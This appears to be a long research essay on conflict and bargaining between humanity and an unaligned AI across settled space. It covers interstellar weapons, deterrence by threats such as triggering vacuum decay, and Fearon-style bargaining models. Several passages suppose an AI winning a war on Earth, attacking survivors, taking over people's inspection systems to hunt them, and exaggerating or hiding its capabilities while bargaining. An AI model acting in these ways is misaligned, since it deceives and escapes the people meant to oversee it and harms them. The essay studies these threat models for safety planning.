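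The anonymous critique objects that deflection is harder than Millidge thinks, because pushing a million-tonne projectile off course could take 10²⁰ joules. The Sun gives off that much energy in less than a millionth of a second. Launching the projectile at 90% of light speed takes about a million times as much, so if the critique's figure is right, it supports Millidge's claim that deflecting projectiles takes far less energy than launching them.

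An attacker would do better to avoid detection or overwhelm the defences. It could keep its projectiles cold and dark, radiate their heat away from the target, and have each one split into many that dodge at random. It could also time waves of projectiles to arrive at the same time as the lasers. The defender could watch for them from outposts far beyond the edge of its galaxy, and spread clouds of dust that would damage them or make them glow. Millidge thinks the defender would probably win this contest too, since projectiles eventually run out of fuel for dodging while a laser powered by a star can keep firing. This contest is the least certain part of the analysis, because it depends on sensors and stealth that nobody has designed.

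### Invasion ships

Lasers and projectiles can wreck a galaxy, but capturing one requires ships that can stop there. A ship that brakes with a rocket has to fire its exhaust towards the defenders, which Wiblin says would make it visible for thousands of years. A magnetic sail would save fuel, but the critique notes that it would also give off radiation as the ship slowed. The invaders would then have to fight an enemy with an entire galaxy's industry, while their own supplies took millions of years to arrive.

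Wiblin thinks invasion could become worthwhile late in a war, after bombardment had badly weakened the defenders. The most promising invaders would be small self-copying probes that slipped through damaged defences and built industry in the wreckage. They could then make weapons and aim them using information that was centuries old instead of millions of years old. To stop them, the defenders would have to keep watching the whole galaxy while under fire.

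Millidge concluded that an attacker would almost certainly use up more resources in such a war than it could gain. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have more of them if it stayed in its own galaxy. An attacker that wanted to harm the other side as an end in itself might still attack. People carrying out a threat would be in much the same position, because they would be accepting a loss to punish the AI.

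Distance also makes bombardment a poor way to force concessions. The attacker would wait five million years to see the effect of its first shot. If the defender surrendered at once, the news would take 2.5 million years to arrive, and shots fired before then would keep landing for at least another 2.5 million years.

### The cost of being hard to hit

The defender's advantage depends on how it has arranged its galaxy. Wiblin advises extracting the hydrogen from the stars and dividing it among billions of habitats, each carrying fuel for billions of years and moving at random. The defender has to do this before any attack, because lasers arrive without warning.

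Dispersal wastes some energy compared with collecting starlight from a Dyson swarm. It also separates computers that would work faster close together, which could matter a great deal to an AI that wants to think as much as possible. It wouldn't hide anyone either, since dispersed habitats give off as much waste heat as concentrated ones, according to the critique.

Greenblatt raised a major argument against his own view that defence dominates. The most efficient large structures may be easy targets because they can't dodge quickly enough. If a settler has to give them up to stay safe, defence greatly reduces how efficiently the settler can use its resources.

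A threat of bombardment could therefore harm an AI even if nobody fired. If dispersal cut the value of its territory by a third, the threatened loss d would be a third, provided that the AI had no other reason to disperse, but it might well have one, such as fear of aliens. An AI could also avoid much of the loss by storing its matter and building efficient structures later, once the expansion of space had carried its rivals out of range. That would not work against rivals in its own group of galaxies, because gravity holds the group together.

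Chain reactions could also favour the attacker. Greenblatt mentioned setting off supernovae, collapsing stars or planets into black holes, and triggering vacuum decay. In a chain reaction, most of the destructive energy comes from the target, so the attacker would not need to send much across space. No one knows whether any of these weapons is possible.

Greenblatt still thinks it about 80% likely that defence dominates in most respects, so whoever reaches resources first can easily hold them. He argues that reaching distant places quickly takes so many resources that a settler can devote a small fraction of its own to defence and be safe from anyone who doesn't use far more. He gave the 80% figure in reply to the talk in which Carlsmith called competition with locusts the hardest problem for good values. He used that figure to estimate that leaving locusts completely unchecked would lose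 about 20% of the future's value on average.

Both numbers are personal judgements that aren't based on a model. The 20% follows from the 80% only if locusts would destroy nearly everything whenever defence doesn't dominate. If they destroyed half in those cases, the average loss would be 10%. The 20% also leaves out anything lost in the race to arrive first.

### War between nearby stars and within one system

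At short range, an attacker has much more recent information and the defender has much less time to respond. The table's last column shows how far a habitat could stray from its expected position if it changed speed by 100 metres per second.

| Distance between the sides | Age of the information when a laser hits | Longest warning of a projectile at 90% of light speed | At 99% | How far a habitat could stray |
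|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 light hours (across part of the solar system) | 10 hours | 33 minutes | 3 minutes | 3,600 km |
| 10 light years (a nearby star) | 20 years | 1.1 years | 37 days | 63 million km |
| 50,000 light years (half the width of the Milky Way) | 100,000 years | 5,600 years | 500 years | 300 billion km |
| 2.5 million light years (Andromeda) | 5 million years | 280,000 years | 25,000 years | 1.7 light years |
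| 100 million light years (a distant cluster) | 200 million years | 11 million years | 1 million years | 67 light years |

An attacker ten light years away could spread the light of a single Sun-like star over every place the habitat might be, and the light would still be more than 20 times as strong as sunlight on Earth. So dodging on this scale would not save a habitat from an attacker who could use a star's whole output. The habitat would have to dodge faster, carry a heavy shield or strike back. Millidge thinks that defenders keep a small advantage between neighbouring stars, but by this calculation they might not have one against lasers.

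Sandberg thinks war is unlikely at some scales but not at others. In Earth orbit, everything is close together, so lasers, missiles and debris are very dangerous. Mars is already hard to hit from Earth because a missile takes months to arrive and the target can move. Better propulsion may make each solar system easy to cross, but at the scale of the galaxy, distance may again protect defenders.

Analysts disagree about whether attack or defence has the advantage, even in the orbits people use now. According to Inkstick, constellations of thousands of small satellites are shifting the balance decisively towards defence, because an attacker can't easily destroy them all. One military analyst argues that orbit favours the attacker, because a defender there has nowhere to hide or dig in and may be far from its supplies.

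The Earth can't dodge a projectile. Korhonen roughly calculated that a simple interstellar probe hitting it at 12% of light speed would release more than 20 times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. In the same calculation, a telescope like Hubble might detect the probe's heat when it was 10 to 20 times as far away as the Sun, which would give 12 to 24 hours' warning. Anyone who deliberately fired such a probe at the Earth would probably make it harder to see.

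People are therefore most vulnerable while they live on one planet, and an AI with a base in the outer solar system might be able to threaten all of them at once.

A galaxy divided between two sides would be dangerous for longer. If people and an AI arrived in Andromeda within a few thousand years of each other and each held half of it, they would be within thousands of light years of each other for as long as both stayed. Threats to attack settled territory would be strongest in such a galaxy, and the AI could make them as effectively as people could.

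### Retaliation by survivors

Korhonen considers whether aliens would attack humanity simply because it might threaten them one day. He compares this with the early Cold War, when some American planners wanted to fight the Soviet Union before it had enough nuclear weapons to do serious damage. They lost the argument partly because some Soviet weapons would have survived. Korhonen thinks aliens attacking across interstellar distances would find it even harder to make sure nobody was left to strike back.

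To escape punishment, the attacker has to find everything that matters, hit it hard enough, permanently destroy the victim's ability to retaliate, and avoid provoking anyone else who sees the attack. Korhonen calculates the chance of punishment by multiplying the probabilities of success at each step and subtracting the result from 1. If the attacker is 95% sure of each step, the chance of punishment is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. At 90%, it is about 34%.

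The first step is especially hard. Even if the Milky Way contained a million civilisations, they would be about 200 light years apart on average, so an attack would arrive at least 400 years after the information it was based on had left the target. A young civilisation might have spread to other worlds in that time. Survivors could also rebuild. At 1% growth a year, 5,000 people would become seven billion in about 1,400 years (Korhonen mistakenly gives a little over 700), which is still a very short time for an attacker that wanted permanent safety. Surviving machines whose industry doubled every year would recover far sooner.

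Korhonen suggests that a threat to destroy between 1% and 10% of everything the attacker has might deter it. He bases this on human nuclear strategy, where some analysts think the ability to destroy ten cities would deter either the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities held about 8% of the country's population.

That threshold would be much too low to deter an AI with proportional goals that could gain a lot by attacking. Suppose such an AI holds half of a galaxy and can take the other half using few resources, but there is an 18.5% chance that survivors will destroy everything it has. It would have 81.5% of the galaxy on average if it attacked and 50% if it kept the peace, so it would attack. If it already held 90% of the galaxy, the same risk would deter it, because attacking would still leave it with 81.5% on average. People with a small share would therefore be safer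 than people with a large one, if they could still threaten the same destruction.

Defence dominance changes this calculation by making conquest take more resources. An AI that would lose more than it gained even without retaliation needs no further deterrent. Korhonen's argument is most useful where an attack would gain the AI slightly more than it lost if nobody survived to retaliate. The argument explains how people might protect what they have settled, but it doesn't give them a way to punish an AI for starting a war on Earth.

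### Whether settled space would be violent

Philosopher Émile Torres expects a settled universe to be full of conflict. In a 2018 Nautilus article, Torres argued that people on different worlds would gradually become different species with different beliefs, and would find it increasingly hard to understand one another's intentions. Each world would arm itself for safety, and its neighbours would see the weapons as a threat and arm themselves too. Governments can break this cycle on Earth, but no government could act in time across interstellar space. A ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take about 80 years to reach a planet 20 light years away, and news of its arrival would take another 20 years to come back.

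Torres doubts that deterrence could keep the peace. With billions of possible attackers, a victim might not know whom to strike back at. New weapons have also often appeared before any defence against them, and even a brief period of vulnerability could be long enough for a civilisation to be annihilated. Torres concludes that people should put off settling space for as long as they can.

In *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), philosopher John Danaher summarises the argument and finds it too pessimistic. People fight over scarce resources and out of fear that neighbours might take them. Colonies that shared no resources and seldom communicated would have little reason to fight, and Danaher wonders why he should care what neighbours 200 light years away are doing.

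Astronomer Milan Ćirković replied much more harshly in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (2018). He argues that a defended planetary system would have an overwhelming advantage in scouting, supply and concentrating its forces, unless the attacker's technology was far ahead. Desperate defenders could destroy most of what the attackers had come for. Attackers would also have easier options, because even if settlers held 99% of the stars in the Milky Way, billions would be undefended.

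Ćirković also dismisses Torres's suggestion that future weapons could destroy whole galaxies. Scattering the Milky Way's stars would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy in the mass of more than 3,000 Suns, and he knows of no process that could release it. By Ord's figure, the Milky Way gives off that much energy as light in about half a million years, so the amount is less prohibitive than it sounds. His stronger objections are that the attack would take tens or hundreds of millions of years, and that scattering the stars might not destroy the enemy's industry.

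Neither of them was writing about a standoff between people and one unaligned AI, which affects both arguments. The problem Torres raises of identifying an attacker would mostly disappear if there were only two sides. The mutual fear would remain, and people might have more trouble understanding an AI's intentions than those of their own descendants.

Ćirković expects advanced machine civilisations to be peaceful because human aggression came from natural selection and machines could leave it behind. But an AI with proportional goals could attack without being aggressive, just because it believed it would gain resources. His point about undefended stars is good while settlement is under way, but no longer applies once everything within reach has an owner. He also writes that there have been no serious strategic studies of interstellar war.

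### When such a threat could deter

Suppose an AI has won the war on Earth and its descendants have settled 99% of the reachable universe, while surviving aligned AIs hold 1%. In the earlier example, a threat certain to take effect had to remove more than five sixths of the AI's winnings. The survivors already deprive it of 1%, so they would have to destroy about another 82% of the reachable universe with their own 1%, or about 82 units of the AI's resources for each unit they spent. If they held 10%, the ratio would be about seven to one.

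If defence dominates, an attacker destroys fewer resources than it uses, so survivors with 1% of the resources could destroy less than another 1%. They would also be unable to reach many of the AI's galaxies, because the expansion of space would have carried those galaxies too far away. A threat to retake or wreck settled territory would then be almost worthless.

If attacking took few enough resources for the threat to work, the AI could use the same weapons against the survivors. At a ratio of 82 to 1, it could destroy everything they held with about one part in 8,000 of the reachable universe's resources. To keep k high, the survivors would have to stay hidden or have already launched their weapons. Defence dominance would help protect them, but the AI would have 99 times their resources. If it was willing to use everything, they would be safe only if attacking took more than 99 times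 the resources that defending did. Millidge's analysis compares two galaxies with similar resources and doesn't show that defence's advantage is nearly that large.

Defence dominance makes it much more important to arrive first. Wiblin concludes that whoever settles a galaxy first will probably keep it, so the brief period of settlement decides almost everything that follows. The AI would permanently lose any space that people reached first and keep any that it reached first, so people would have to deter it before its probes arrived, by threatening to stop them or to get there ahead of them. Defence dominance would also give an AI that kept the peace less reason to fear that people would seize its share later, which makes the offer of a share more convincing.

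If offence dominates, the threat doesn't expire, but both sides face it. *Colder War*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, lists four conditions that made a first strike tempting early in the Cold War: an attacker could strike everywhere at once, each strike would be devastating, nobody could guard against it, and the victim would not see it coming in time to respond. Lasers aimed at fixed structures around nearby stars could meet all four conditions. Each side would then have reason to attack before the other could disperse or hide its weapons.

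An AI that foresaw this would also value peace less. If it thought there was a 50% chance that people would destroy the 10% of space they had promised it, that share would be worth only as much to it as a guaranteed 5%. If the AI had a 60% chance of winning on Earth, the kd needed to deter it would then rise from 0.83 to 0.92.

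## Threatening to ruin the prize

The most extreme threat against an unaligned AI would be to ruin everything at once, so that an AI that won would get almost nothing. This would avoid having to overcome the defender one star or galaxy at a time, as an attack on settled space must. The threatened loss d would be close to 1, and the threat would depend on k, the probability that somebody could and would carry it out after the AI had won.

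### Why having little to lose helps

*The strategy-stealing assumption* describes a case in which 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it. They risk their 1% of the world to gain another 49%, so even if they always carry out the threat when the majority refuses, they gain on average from making it as long as the majority gives in more than 2% of the time. The majority keeps 50% if it gives in, and 99% if it refuses and the threat is a bluff, so it should give in if it thinks the threat is more than about 49.5% likely to be genuine. Christiano had no strong view on how serious this problem was, though he could imagine it being a big deal.

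Christiano worried less about recklessness. An agent that doesn't care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous strategies, or make commitments that help it bargain but might sacrifice part of the universe, and cautious agents can't do the same. He thought this probably mattered little, because a deliberate attempt to wipe out humanity seemed far more likely to succeed than carelessness was to do it by accident. Few people would make such an attempt, but he doubted they were rare enough to make carelessness the greater risk. He added that technology could change this and that he could easily be wrong already.

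An AI that had won a war on Earth would be in the position of the 99%, with nearly everything to lose, and the survivors would be in the position of the 1%. So a threat to ruin the prize could favour people for once, depending on how much they would mind losing it themselves.

### The button game with other values

Wei Dai's button game shows how much that matters. For easier comparison, let each player value its own victory at 1 and a loss by both at 0. A values B's victory at v, which is two thirds in Dai's version, while B values A's victory at 0.

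If A passes, B will press, because 0.6 is better than the 0.5 that B would get by passing. Passing is therefore worth 0.6v to A, which is less than the v from surrendering if A sees any value in B's victory. That leaves A to choose between surrendering and pressing, which is worth 0.6, so A surrenders only if v is more than 0.6. Dai's value of two thirds is just high enough for A to surrender. If A valued B's victory at half of its own, A would press, with a 40% chance of ruin for both.

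Dai didn't consider what happens if B also sees some value in A's victory. If B values it at w, passing is worth 0.5 + 0.5w to B, which is more than 0.6 if w is more than 0.2. The same calculation gives the outcome for every combination of values.

| How much A values B's victory | If B values A's victory at less than 20% of its own | If B values A's victory at more than 20% of its own |
|---|---|---|
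| Less than 20% of its own | A presses | A presses |
| 20% to 60% | A presses | both pass |
| More than 60% | A surrenders | both pass |

If both players see even modest value in the other's victory, neither presses. If only A sees such value in B's victory, A either surrenders or presses before B can.

Suppose people are A and an unaligned AI with proportional goals is B. To the AI, a victory for people is worth the share of space they would leave it. If they would leave it nothing, it will press the button given the chance. If they would leave it 25%, it would rather pass. People would also rather pass if they saw at least a quarter as much value in a universe run by the AI as in their own. If an AI had modest needs that people had promised to meet, it might value their victory at 99% of its own. It would then be the cautious player, and reckless people could make it surrender.

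### What people would lose by ruining the universe

People who see no value in a universe run by an unaligned AI would lose nothing by ruining it. If the AI would fill space with paperclips, with nobody there to experience anything, an empty universe might seem no worse to them.

Other people might see some value there, because the AI's descendants might have lives worth living or carry on some of what people care about. Christiano finds it fairly clear that he should empathise with later human generations, but much less clear under what conditions he should empathise with AI. Anyone who shares this uncertainty has a reason to hesitate before destroying everything the AI might build.

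The universe may also contain other civilisations, which have no part in the dispute. Suppose people value those civilisations' future at c, on the same scale as before, and that only ruin would destroy it. Pressing the button is then worth 0.6(1 + c), and surrendering is worth v + c. If people care as much about the other civilisations as about their own victory (c = 1), they should surrender once v exceeds 0.2, instead of 0.6. If c is more than 1.5, they should surrender even if they place no value on the AI's victory.

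Dai's game also gives B more reason to risk ruin than the survivors of a lost war would have. B presses the button because it offers a 60% chance of winning. The survivors would have no chance of winning and would be choosing between a universe worth v and one worth nothing. If v is even slightly above zero, they should leave the AI alone, and the AI could work this out.

People could still make the threat believable if they thought a universe run by the AI would be worse than nothing, for example because it would contain immense suffering. Stone, who has also written about dangers that could end a galaxy-wide civilisation, thinks the most likely motive for causing such a disaster is a wish to end suffering. But people with that motive might be wrong about the AI or decide that a universe run by other people was also worse than nothing, and keeping the peace would not protect the AI from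 them.

The alternative is to build a machine that carries out the threat automatically. This makes retaliation more certain even if people have second thoughts, but they also can't stop the machine if it is wrong about who has won, or if the AI turns out to be kinder than they expected.

### Vacuum decay

Vacuum decay is the best-known candidate for ruining everything at once. Physicists describe empty space in terms of fields, such as the electromagnetic field, that have settled into a state of low energy. This state may be only a local minimum, like a dip partway down a hillside where a ball has come to rest. The vacuum would then be metastable, meaning it could last for an extremely long time, but a small region might still drop into a state of even lower energy. The energy released would make the surrounding space drop too, creating a bubble that would spread at almost the speed of light.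 Inside the bubble, particles would have different masses and interact differently, so nothing made of ordinary atoms could survive.

A bubble that started here would threaten roughly everything a settler from Earth could reach, because the expansion of space would limit the bubble just as it limits probes. Neither could travel farther than light can between now and the end of the universe, a distance that *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) calls the event horizon.

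The AI would gain little by leaving first. If its probes left at 99% of light speed and a bubble started a thousand years later, the bubble would overtake them after about 99,000 light years. At 99.9% of light speed, they would travel about a million light years before being overtaken, less than halfway to Andromeda. The AI would have no warning, and moving at random wouldn't help.

The expansion of space would eventually provide some protection. One commenter on Stone's work estimated that our group of galaxies will lose all contact with the others in 100 to 150 billion years. After that, a bubble that started in one group could not reach the others, so an AI spread across many groups would no longer risk losing everything at once.

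Nobody knows whether the vacuum is metastable. The Standard Model is the best-tested theory of particles, and extending it to energies far beyond any yet tested suggests that the vacuum is metastable. According to *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026), such a vacuum would last much longer than the present age of the universe if left alone.

The answer depends on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known particle. The vacuum is completely stable only if that mass is below 171.53 ± 0.42 GeV (a unit of mass in particle physics). The standard average of measurements and a result from CMS, an experiment at CERN, are both within about one standard deviation of this limit. Another estimate is about 2.6 standard deviations above it. Undiscovered particles could also change the answer.

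### Whether anyone could trigger it

Specialists disagree widely about whether the vacuum is metastable. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (2025), Stone, Saleh and colleagues wrote to 105 specialists and received 20 replies. Respondents gave metastability an average probability of 45.6%, but seven answered between 70% and 95%, seven answered 10% or less, and six chose 50%, often to indicate that the question has no answer yet. Even if the vacuum is metastable, it might be impossible to make it decay.

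The survey also asked how likely it is that arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger a decay if the vacuum is metastable. Eleven respondents answered 0%, and five answered between 90% and 100%. Stone and colleagues report an average of 18.8%, which must be a mistake, because the individual answers they describe imply an average above 25%. An average is a poor summary of these answers anyway, since most respondents thought it impossible and a quarter thought it almost certain.

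Respondents who thought it was possible argued that a sufficiently determined civilisation could eventually do anything the laws of physics allow. Stone found this convincing. A commenter objected that the laws of physics can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but nobody could build one because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. A lower-energy vacuum might likewise be possible in theory but never achievable in practice.

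The most common counterargument was that anything able to trigger a decay would already have done so, either in the hot early universe or in some violent event since. Physicist Lev Okun, who studied such bubbles in the 1970s, recalls in *Spacetime and vacuum as seen from Moscow* that he shivered when he first thought a particle collider might create one, then reassured himself that all possible collisions had already taken place in the early universe. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov rejected this, because nobody had collided two nuclei of lead. It later turned out that nature had produced about 10⁴⁷ energetic collisions between iron nuclei, far more than any future collider would produce between heavy nuclei.

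This is reassuring about colliders but less so about what a far more advanced civilisation might do. Strumia (2023), in *Triggering Higgs vacuum decay*, calculated that collisions between a few particles are exponentially unlikely to cause a decay, however energetic the collisions. He concluded that collisions between cosmic rays are safe even if there have been up to 10⁶⁰ times as many at the highest energies as physicists usually estimate. But if such collisions would be harmless even in a metastable vacuum, their having done no harm is little evidence of whether something else could cause a decay.

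Some specialists refused to take part in the survey because they feared the media would use it to suggest that existing colliders are dangerous, although the survey has no bearing on that question. Stone and colleagues speculate that the same fear may have led some respondents to give estimates that were too low.

Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 10% chance that vacuum decay is both possible and something technology could trigger. Suppose an AI believed this figure and was certain that survivors would trigger a decay if they could. In the earlier example, where the AI had a 60% chance of winning, the threat would reduce the share of space people had to offer it only from 60% to 54%.

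This still overstates the strength of the threat. Respondents who thought a decay was possible generally expected triggering it to be very hard even for a civilisation with the resources of a whole galaxy, and the survivors of a lost war would have far less. An advanced AI might also understand the physics better than the people threatening it, and if it knew that a decay was impossible, the threat would not work. People also could not show that they could carry out the threat, as countries did by testing nuclear weapons, because any successful test would destroy everyone.

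### Other dangers and slower ruin

Stone has listed several other disasters that might spread across a galaxy. One is strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself on contact. Stone guesses there is a 20% chance that it is possible and, if it is, an 80% chance that it could end a galactic civilisation, though he thinks an advanced civilisation could probably contain it. Self-copying machines that attack every settlement they find are almost certainly possible, and he gives them a 75% chance of ending a galactic civilisation. He expects that his list covers fewer than half of the real dangers.

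A commenter doubted the figure for self-copying machines because an advanced civilisation could probably watch for them and destroy them while they were still weak. They would face the same difficulties as any other invader against a prepared defender. Strange matter would have to travel from star to star, so an AI might have time to respond to that too. Vacuum decay would be more extreme than either threat because, unlike them, it would spread at almost light speed and no known defence could stop it.

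Stone argues that if such dangers are real, somebody will almost certainly trigger one eventually, because a galaxy would contain billions of independent civilisations with billions of years to do it. This assumes that each attempt has its own small chance of success. But if physics makes vacuum decay impossible to trigger, no number of attempts will cause it. So if there is a 10% chance that anyone can trigger it, the total risk from vacuum decay can't exceed 10%.

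Survivors might instead try to use up or scatter the resources the AI wants. This relies on better-known physics, but it is extremely slow. Even if someone could make the Sun burn a thousand times faster, it would last about 10 million years, and more than 99% of its mass would remain. An AI that could extract energy by feeding matter to black holes could still use most of that mass.

Pulling a star apart isn't much better. By rough calculation, overcoming the Sun's gravity would take as much energy as the Sun gives off in tens of millions of years. The hydrogen would then spread through space, where an AI might still collect it. To deny the AI these resources permanently, survivors would have to drop most of the star into a black hole that the AI could never use, or send the matter beyond the AI's reach.

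Survivors would also have to do this at many stars. In the earlier example, a threat certain to take effect had to remove more than 83% of the AI's winnings, so survivors would have to ruin more than 83% of the reachable universe before the AI could use it. But if they could reach that many galaxies first, they could settle them instead. The AI would lose the same amount, and the survivors would gain the galaxies, which would give them a much better reason to follow through. Slow ruin makes sense only where survivors could reach a galaxy first but couldn't hold it.

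### Accidents

If people did have a quick way to ruin everything, they would have to prevent accidents for as long as they kept it. A one-in-a-million chance of an accident each century adds up to about 1% over a million years and about 63% over 100 million years. Settling the reachable universe takes billions of years, so even at this level of safety an accident would be almost certain if people kept the threat in place throughout.

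Spreading the means among many survivors would make it harder for the AI to destroy them all, but would also create more places where something could go wrong. Toby Ord illustrated this in a comment on Stone's work with a simple model in which each settled planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying every planet. If a few planets survive, they can resettle the rest.

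In Ord's illustrative example, a civilisation on one planet has about a 10% chance of ending each century. With two planets, the risk falls to about 1%, and it is lowest with around six, at roughly seven in a million. Beyond that, each new planet adds more danger than protection, and with a million planets the risk is about 63% per century. The same trade-off would apply to a hidden arsenal. More copies would raise k, but beyond some point the added risk of accident would outweigh the benefit.

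The risk of accidents would also make peace less attractive to the AI. Suppose people promised it 10% of space, but there was a 20% chance that their arsenal would eventually destroy everything by accident. The promise would then be worth only 8% of space to the AI. The required kd would rise from 0.83 to 0.87, so part of the threat's effect would only offset the danger the threat had created.

### Imitation by the AI

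An AI could make the same threat against people. If it learned from their arsenal that universal ruin was possible, it might well build an arsenal of its own, and the threat would then favour whichever side had less to lose.

Suppose people and an AI agree to divide space 90 to 10, and either could destroy everything. The AI then demands half. People would keep 50% by giving in, so they should refuse only if they think the risk of ruin is below about 44%. The AI's share would rise from 10% to 50% if it succeeded, so it would accept a risk of up to 80%. People would probably back down first, especially if they also cared about other civilisations.

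A threat that helped people before they reached an agreement could help the AI overturn the agreement later. A larger share would give the AI more to lose and make it more cautious. At 40% of space, it would accept at most a 20% risk of ruining the prize to reach 50%, while people would accept a risk of up to about 17% to keep their 60%. But third parties with tiny shares would still have very little to lose, and any that obtained the means to carry out the threat could make the same demand of both sides.

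### Conflict with policing

Since a single user could ruin everything, the obvious protection is to make sure nobody has the means. Stone has suggested limiting the resources any one civilisation can own, so that none has enough to cause a disaster, with a more powerful enforcer to uphold the limit. He worries that a galactic enforcer could become corrupt, threaten people's freedom, or cause a disaster itself. It is also unclear where to set the limit, because nobody knows how much energy a disaster would take. Another option is to build monitoring into every settlement and delete whatever it records that is unrelated to dangerous projects.

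People couldn't easily support such a system while keeping a doomsday threat of their own. To survive an AI's victory, their arsenal would have to be hidden where the AI couldn't find it, so inspectors couldn't find it either. Other groups would have no reason to accept inspection if people refused it. An AI with a promised share of space would also have good reason to search for the arsenal, even in peacetime.

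Christiano pointed out that a majority doesn't always have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from doing something bad. While people and aligned AIs hold most of the resources, stopping an unaligned AI from acquiring the means of universal ruin is better than building a matching arsenal. If the unaligned AI won, though, it would be the majority. It would probably take over whatever inspection system people had built and use it to look for survivors.

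## Dividing space by agreement

Even a threat that survived such a search would deter an AI only if the AI did better by keeping the peace than by fighting. People would have to offer it something, most obviously a share of space. Political scientists have studied similar bargains between countries for decades, and their work helps explain why most disputes end without a war and some don't.

### The bargaining model of war

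War destroys things that both sides want. If two countries agree on each side's odds of winning, they should be able to divide what they are disputing in line with those odds instead of fighting, and share what war would have destroyed. James Fearon built his bargaining model of war around this idea in 1995. The philosopher Simon Goldstein applies it to people and AIs whose goals conflict in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*

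Let q be the AI's chance of winning, as before, and let w be the fraction of the total that the war would destroy. Fighting is worth q(1 − w) to the AI and (1 − q)(1 − w) to people. The AI will accept any share above q(1 − w), and people will give up any share below 1 − (1 − q)(1 − w). The gap between those limits is always w, because an agreement saves what the war would destroy. If the AI has a 60% chance of winning and the war would destroy a fifth of everything, the AI would accept as little as 48% and people would give up as much as 68%, a gap of 20 points.

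How a threat changes these limits depends on who gets what the AI loses. Suppose that war would destroy nothing, so the only split both sides would accept is 60% for the AI and 40% for people. If survivors were certain to ruin half of what the AI won, the AI would accept as little as 30%. People would still expect 40% from a war, so both sides would accept any split that gave the AI between 30% and 60%. If survivors were certain to capture that half instead, the AI would again accept as little as 30%, but people would expect 70% from a war and would offer no more than 30%. The threat to capture is better for people, but it leaves neither side anything to gain from a deal.

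There is more room for a deal if the two sides want different things. Suppose people put 90% of the value of everything on the Earth and 10% on space, while the AI cares only about space. With a 60% chance of winning a war, the AI would insist on 60% of space. People would keep the Earth and the other 40% of space, which is worth 94% of everything to them. A war would be worth only 40% to them, even if it destroyed nothing. But the Earth alone would still be worth 90% to them, so the AI could demand all of space.

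Goldstein limits his analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. He compares a much stronger AI to a person stepping on an anthill, who has no need to bargain with the ants. In the model, such an AI would have q close to 1 and w close to 0, so it would reject any deal that gave it less than almost everything.

### What an agreement not to race is worth

The same reasoning applies to a race for unclaimed space. In Wei Dai's model, two sides contest an empty galaxy. If each starts with half a galaxy, its fallback, or what it can expect without an agreement, is 0.75. Without a race, they would have 2 between them, so an agreement gains them 0.5 in total. Splitting that gain evenly leaves each side with 1.

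If people start with 0.99 and the AI with 0.01, the fallbacks are 1.80 and 0.10, which leaves a gain of only 0.10 to divide. An even split gives people 1.85 and the AI 0.15, so an AI that started with 1% of everything owned would end up with 7.5% of both galaxies. Other splits are possible, because the AI would accept anything above 0.10 and people anything above 1.80.

The next table shows what happens with the same 99–1 start under other rules for deciding who gets the second galaxy.

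| What decides the second galaxy | AI's fallback | People's fallback | Left to share | AI after an even split | People after an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of effort | 0.10 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.85 |
| Share of effort squared | 0.03 | 1.90 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 1.94 |
| Larger effort wins outright | 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.985 |
| Share of effort, but effort beyond a millionth of a galaxy is useless | 0.51 | 1.49 | almost none | 0.51 | 1.49 |

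In every row, the amount left to share is the amount the race would have used up. In the last row that is almost nothing, but the AI would still insist on 0.51 because it could get that much by racing.

If a race for the whole reachable universe would waste only a millionth of it, people and the AI could save that millionth, which is still about 20,000 galaxies, by agreeing not to race. People could not extract more than that from the AI by threatening to waste those galaxies. A threat to race might win a larger concession if people would reach most of the galaxies first, because the AI would be giving up only what it expected to lose anyway.

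Carlsmith is optimistic that rivals other than locusts could avoid many wasteful races, because better technology may help them make firm commitments. These rivals have the most incentive to agree when a race would be ruinous, but the least in the case that is most likely given the physics.

### Disagreement about who would win

A deal also requires the two sides to agree roughly on who would win a war. If war would destroy a fraction w of everything, and the AI puts its own chance of winning at q₁ while people put the AI's chance at q₂, both can accept a deal only if q₁ − q₂ is at most w/(1 − w). The AI's estimate can therefore exceed people's by up to 25 percentage points when war would destroy a fifth of everything, but by only about one point when it would destroy 1%.

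Goldstein thinks people and AIs would find it unusually hard to agree. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be used to work out its chance of winning a war. People and AIs have never fought one, biological weapons might not harm machines, and AIs could make decisions in nanoseconds. People also know little about how an AI forms its plans, and AIs often behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar situations.

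This could leave both sides equally unsure, which would not prevent a deal. But Goldstein adds that people and AIs may analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people may assume AIs will always be docile and put their own chance of winning at 100%. Each side also has a reason to bluff. His remedies include better tests of the abilities that matter in war, war games, more research into how AIs reason, and building AIs that weigh evidence as people do.

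A bargain over space would raise further questions that nobody can answer yet, such as how fast probes can fly and how easily a settler can defend a galaxy. An AI might work out the answers before people do and have good reason to exaggerate or hide them. If it claimed that its probes could outrun anything people could build, people might be unable to check until the probes had left.

### When one side grows faster before departure

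Even two sides that agree about the odds of winning a war may fight if they expect those odds to change. Suppose an AI would have a 30% chance of winning today and an 80% chance in ten years, and that a war at either time would destroy a fifth of everything. If people fought today, they could expect 56% of the original total. If they waited, the AI could later demand at least the 64% it would expect from a war, leaving them 36% or less.

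Both sides would prefer a lasting split of space, with 60% for people and 40% for the AI, to a war today. But after ten years people would have received almost none of their share, so the AI could renegotiate before it had given up much. People might therefore attack while they had the advantage, and an AI that expected this might attack first.

Goldstein expects shifts like this because AIs improve with more data and computing power, sometimes gain abilities suddenly, and may learn to improve themselves. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational opponents can keep bargaining through a gradual shift, which makes sudden jumps more dangerous.

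Some agreements would themselves change the balance of power. Goldstein's example is the Golan Heights in 1967, high ground that would have given whoever held it a military advantage. Control of Mercury and the orbits close to the Sun would give a much larger advantage, because whoever built a Dyson swarm there could shut the other side out.

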